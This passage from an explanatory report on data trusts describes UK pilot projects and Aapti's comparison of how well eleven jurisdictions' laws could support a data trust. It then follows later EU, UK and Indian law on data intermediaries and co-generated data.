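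Two architects, Natasha Nicholson and Pamela Charlick, led the Brixham pilot. They wanted residents to decide together how to use local data, for example to improve health or protect the environment. Prospect Brixham's *Our Data Our Place* (2022) describes a year-long project "to establish a community data trust", with workshops and a data competition. Prospect Brixham has outlasted that project, which is encouraging but isn't evidence that Brixham got a data trust. The University of Plymouth's *Stories of Us* describes another project, in which Prospect Brixham is a partner in 2026 with the University of Cambridge and others. That project starts from people's sense that they have little control over decisions about their neighbourhoods.

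The GP pilot followed public opposition to a new system for collecting patients' GP records, which NHS Digital, then the health service's data body in England, announced in 2021. More than a million people opted out of sharing their data within a month, and the scheme was paused. According to the University of Manchester's *General Practice Data Trust (GPDT) Projects*, a team in Manchester set out to learn why they had objected and whether they would accept a data trust instead.

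The team ran surveys and interviews, and held two focus groups with 24 people in total. Clinical Services Journal's *Patients happy to share data but want greater control* reports that participants supported medical research but disliked companies making money from their data. According to the Patient Information Forum, they generally liked the idea of a legal trust and wanted patients to serve as trustees alongside medical and technical experts. But they also wanted continuing control over their data, possibly deciding case by case. That would make the trust more like Open Humans and leave its trustees with less to decide.

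The Manchester team then built a portal through which people could control how researchers used their records, and tested it with two more focus groups, whose participants broadly supported it. The team found that the biggest remaining challenge was how much more many people would need to learn about health data before they could take control of it. In December 2024, Redhead, Bowden and colleagues were still considering the case for a charitable GP data trust in *Unlocking the promise of UK health data*.

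Jessica Bell of the University of Warwick led the Scottish pilot, which had an existing community in the families taking part in Born in Scotland, a study that follows children from before birth. The university's *Research Outputs* lists a blog, an infographic and an animation from July 2023. Almost three years after the launch, researchers were still asking participants what they thought of the idea of a data trust. Born in Scotland's *Participant Information Sheet* (2025) invites up to 15 of them to watch a three-minute video and discuss whether they would trust a data trust with their health data.

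Bell (2025) summarises the pilot's findings in *Data Trusts for Health Research*, an abstract for a conference talk that was later cancelled. The findings cover participants' preferences, ways to involve children in decisions and whether data trustees should become a profession. Bell presents them as considerations for future development, and the abstract does not report that the families' data ever passed to trustees.

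## Whether the idea fits different legal systems

Delacroix and Lawrence based their 2019 proposal on the English legal trust, but they thought it could work outside English law. Trust law developed in common-law countries, where judges made much of the law case by case. The Data Trusts Initiative, which Delacroix and Lawrence set up, later told the EU in its *Response to the consultation on the Data Governance Act* that the principles of trust law "have equivalents across jurisdictions".

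The Aapti Institute examined that claim in the legal half of *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts*. Amrita Nanda, Bilal Mohamed and Astha Kapoor compared eleven jurisdictions in the summer of 2021 by reading statutes, bills and policy papers and interviewing experts.

### From a data trust's job to the laws it needs

Checking which countries have trusts would not have settled much. Most civil-law countries, whose law rests on written codes, do not recognise them, but other rules there might bind a trustee just as tightly. The reviewers therefore started with what a data trust does:

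1. They gave it five roles: protecting members, empowering them, generating value, negotiating and staying accountable.
2. They turned the roles into eight functions, such as providing redress after misuse.
3. They asked which laws make those functions possible, and arrived at three building blocks.
4. They chose four measures for each building block and judged how clearly each country defined them.

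Data rights counted most among the three building blocks, and they include permission for trustees to exercise a member's rights on her behalf. Data-sharing policies include technical standards, common formats and rules for particular sectors. Without these, a member might have a right to her data but receive a file that no other system can read. Where a country had no fiduciary obligations, the reviewers looked for the nearest equivalent.

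The reviewers rated the results on a "preparedness" scale from red, for weak or unclear rules, to green, for robust ones. They found it hard to place any country at either end, since even the GDPR's right to erasure has exceptions. They counted bills and policy papers as well as laws in force. They left out the United States because it regulates personal data sector by sector.

The scale measures clarity on paper, and practice can lag far behind. Brazil had a law much like the GDPR, but the reviewers cite a 2020 survey in which 70% of respondents had never heard of it, and another in which nearly 60% of technology companies did not yet comply. A strong result on one building block also cannot make up for a gap in another. Excellent data standards and strict trustees are of little use to a Delacroix–Lawrence trust if nobody is allowed to exercise members' rights on their behalf.

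### Eleven jurisdictions in 2021

| Jurisdiction | Trusts | Which of access, erasure and portability the reviewers found | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Common-law trusts | All three | Most suitable place for a data trust under trust law |
| Germany | No English-style trust | All three | Robust rights, but no way to mandate them |
| Canada | Common-law trusts; a civil-law trust in Quebec | Access | Flexible trusts in Quebec, missing rights |
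| India | Trusts under an 1882 statute | Access | Weak rights, and doubt about whether a trust can hold them |
| South Africa | Trusts under a 1988 statute | Access, limited erasure | New data law of uncertain scope |
| South Korea | Trusts under a 2011 statute | Access, erasure | Representatives can make requests; doubt about whether a trust can hold the rights |
| Australia | Common-law trusts | Access; a form of portability in banking | Missing rights would restrict trustees |
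| Singapore | Common-law trusts | Access, portability | Good conditions for data trusts |
| Kenya | Common-law trusts | Access, portability | Weak infrastructure and regulatory capacity |
| Brazil | None | All three | Would need new legislation |
| Ghana | Unclear how far people rely on them | Access | Strong political will, little data-sharing policy |

The country pages are not always consistent. For example, the reviewers' conclusion on Singapore includes a right to erasure that is missing from their description of its law.

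They ranked England first for trust law, but South Korea was arguably closer to the 2019 design. Its Personal Information Protection Act lets a representative request access, correction or erasure on someone's behalf, which Delacroix and Lawrence found missing from the GDPR. Its Trust Act defines property broadly and imposes duties of care, loyalty and impartiality. If a trustee breaches those duties, beneficiaries can claim any resulting profits even when the trust has lost nothing. South Korea did not yet have a general right to portability, though an amendment was on the way. Nobody had established whether data rights could be held in trust.

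### England and Wales

English trustees owe a stricter duty of loyalty than most other fiduciaries, such as company directors. A court can remove a trustee who breaches this duty, or make the trustee pay compensation or give up profits. English law also included the GDPR's data rights, which the UK kept after leaving the EU.

The reviewers noted that different rules, including database rights and trade secret protection, apply to different kinds of data, so trustees might not know what they could use. They also noted that private trusts have no regulator, whereas charitable trusts answer to the Charity Commission, and thought some regulation in advance might be worth considering for data trusts.

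The reviewers said less about a bigger gap in the GDPR, which does not let people authorise others to exercise their rights for them. In their pages on Germany, they wrote that this "greatly hinders" anything like a data trust. The UK had copied the same rules, so the objection applied equally to England. England's advantage was the court decision behind McFarlane's workaround, which the reviewers doubted courts elsewhere would follow.

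### Germany

Germany's nearest equivalent to a trust is the *Treuhand*. One person transfers an asset to another, who becomes its owner but must manage it under a mandate, a form of agency. The reviewers could not tell whether this arrangement would cover a data trust. The GDPR's limits on delegation also applied in Germany, and it was unclear whether people could let someone else consent for them.

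A German data trust could include a duty of loyalty in its contracts instead. German law requires more good faith between contracting parties than English law does, and a court can enforce the agreement. But every member would need a contract with the trustee, and the reviewers thought German courts might have less freedom than English ones to examine a trustee's judgement when members' interests conflict.

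The reviewers took some encouragement from Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which saw potential in data trust schemes and wanted the Civil Code to recognise fiduciary duties for data controllers. The fiduciary proposal is closer to Balkin's "information fiduciaries" than to a data trust, because it would place the duty of loyalty on the organisations that already hold the data.

### Canada and the Quebec trust

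Most of Canada has common-law trusts, but Quebec's Civil Code defines its own kind of trust. The settlor sets property aside for a purpose, which may be commercial, and a trustee administers it for that purpose. Nobody owns the property while it is in the trust, so the reviewers concluded that the question of who owns data "does not arise".

That goes a little too far, because a Quebec trust needs no owner but still needs property for the settlor to set aside. Someone would have to show that data rights qualify. Quebec's trust law does show that civil law can require trustees to be loyal. Trustees there owe duties of prudence, diligence and loyalty, and settlors, beneficiaries and other interested people can take them to court.

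Quebec trustees had few data rights they could use in 2021. Canada's federal privacy law gave people only limited rights to see and correct their data. A federal bill proposed rights to erasure and portability, and Quebec had passed a law that would introduce a portability right in 2024.

### India

India has had a trusts statute since 1882, and its Supreme Court has described the fiduciary's duty as "undivided loyalty". But the statute requires the subject of a trust to be property transferable to the beneficiary, and a data right that only its original holder can exercise fits badly with that wording. India also had little case law on the question and no general data protection law.

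Two Indian proposals used the language of trusts for other things. The 2019 data protection bill called any organisation that decides how to use personal data a "data fiduciary", but required these organisations to put people's interests first only when handling children's data. A government committee proposed "data trustees" to exercise a community's rights over non-personal data. It based those rights on a constitutional principle that the control of resources should serve the common good. The committee's proposal went further than Delacroix and Lawrence in recognising groups, but the reviewers found no procedure for holding the trustees accountable.

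### The "data trust conundrum"

Aapti's reviewers repeatedly questioned whether data trusts fit different legal systems. The idea of a data trust rests on English trust law, and even countries that inherited trusts from England have developed them differently. Under Indian and South African law, for example, trustee and beneficiary cannot both own the same asset in different senses, as they can in England. Kenyans tend to use companies where the English might use a trust. In some Commonwealth countries, putting trust law into a statute may have narrowed it.

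The reviewers suggested that legal obstacles might explain why none of the surveyed projects met GPAI's definition. Such obstacles can only be part of the explanation, because nobody had confirmed a working data trust in England either.

The usual reply to this problem is that other legal forms can impose similar duties, as GPAI's definition allows. Whether such an arrangement is still a data trust in Delacroix and Lawrence's sense probably depends on what a single unhappy member could do about a disloyal trustee.

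In Quebec or South Korea, a beneficiary could sue the trustee directly for disloyalty, so a data trust there would be a true data trust if the law let it hold her rights. In Germany, her position would depend on her contract. For Ghana, the reviewers imagined a company whose members are shareholders and whose directors manage the data. Directors owe their duties to the company, so a member could sue only on its behalf and would lack the protection of a data trust.

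The reviewers warned against promoting data trusts where another model would need less new law. They suggested cooperatives or data exchanges for Germany, Canada, South Korea and Singapore. Including Singapore is odd, because they thought its trusts would suit the purpose well.

### What EU law now allows

The EU's Data Governance Act sets rules for data intermediaries, which help people and organisations to share data. The interim version of *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* quotes a recital, or explanatory note, from the Act's first draft, which said that rights under the GDPR "cannot be conferred or delegated to a data cooperative". The final version quotes a softer recital, under which people "cannot relinquish such rights". The change matters because someone who cannot give up a right may still be able to ask another person to use it.

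The Data Trusts Initiative offered undivided loyalty and court supervision as lessons for designing intermediaries, but did not ask the EU to amend the recital. This was a modest request from a programme whose founders had wanted legislators to let people delegate their data rights.

The EU adopted the Data Governance Act in 2022. It requires an intermediary that helps people exercise their data rights to act in their best interest, which the recitals describe as a fiduciary duty. But the Act does not create a general power for people to hand their rights to a trustee who decides how to use them.

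In *On regulation for data trusts*, the German researchers Specht-Riemenschneider and Blankertz (2021) use "data trust" for any organisation that lawfully manages data for others, which is much looser than the 2019 definition. They criticised the draft Act for applying the same rules to every kind of data trust. They proposed certifying services that manage personal data for consumers, letting certified services give or refuse consent for their users, and obliging large platforms to cooperate. Data trusts badly need that last obligation, because platforms could otherwise ignore their requests. The researchers also doubted that anyone but a government would run a service that had to be strictly neutral, a funding problem that Delacroix and Lawrence's trustees share.

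In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" that would repeal the Act and move its rules into the Data Act, another EU law on data sharing. Kennedys' *Repeals effected by the Digital Omnibus Regulation proposal* describes the repeal as consolidation, not a withdrawal of protections. But the proposal would also change the rules for intermediaries, which must currently notify the authorities before offering their services. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, registration would become voluntary, and only registered services could use the EU's official label.

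EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns in *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* that this could make the EU's safeguards for intermediaries nominal. The criticism is strongest if the duties bind only registered services, because an intermediary could then avoid the duty of loyalty by not registering.

EU governments have been revising the proposal. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) describes an April draft that would require intermediaries to offer fair and non-discriminatory access, including on price. The governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data. This helps data trusts, since their members' rights cover only personal data. The European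 Parliament's talks then stalled over a split in its largest political group, according to *Digital Omnibus* (December 2026), an article by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. The 2022 Act remains in force until Parliament and the governments agree.

### Later law in the UK and India

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers create schemes for particular sectors under which a company must pass a customer's data to a person the customer has authorised. That person may also be able to take some actions for the customer. The Act does not give people a general power to delegate their rights of access, erasure and portability, and it does not itself make the authorised person a fiduciary. But a data trust could seek authorisation under a scheme, and English trust law could supply a fiduciary duty. Of the routes open since 2021, this may be the most practical for a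 trust that wants data from existing holders, though only in sectors where ministers have created a scheme.

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act, passed in 2023, lets people give, review and withdraw consent through a consent manager, a registered company that acts on their behalf. Rules issued in November 2025 require consent managers to act in a fiduciary capacity towards their users, and set registration to begin a year later. This is a strong duty, but consent managers only carry out each person's choices and do not bargain for a group. The Act also omits the right to portability proposed in the 2019 bill.

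### Data that several people produce

All these laws start from an individual's rights over data about herself. But much data has several sources. A farmer and the maker of her tractor, for example, both contribute to the record of how the tractor runs. People often call such data "co-generated". Aapti's reviewers asked whether a data trust could hold rights in co-generated data, and how a minority within the trust could withdraw its rights from the pool.

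The EU's Data Act, adopted in 2023, addresses part of this for connected products. The farmer, or someone acting for her, can require the data holder to share the tractor's data with a third party. Delacroix and Lawrence wanted rights that people could delegate in this way, but this right belongs to the product's user and not to a wider group.

GPAI took up the question of group rights in a later project, co-led by the legal scholar Christiane Wendehorst. According to CEIMIA's *From co-generated data to generative artificial intelligence*, the project aims to examine whether groups as well as individuals should have rights in co-generated data, and whether people who contributed nothing to the data might have similar rights. It also aims to bring different countries' rules closer together.

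Group rights could help with the household loyalty card and the family genome, where one person's decision can reveal information about others. But they would also complicate setting up a trust. An individual can place her own rights in a trust and later withdraw them, while a group must first decide who may do so on its behalf. Members who disagree may have no separate right to take elsewhere.
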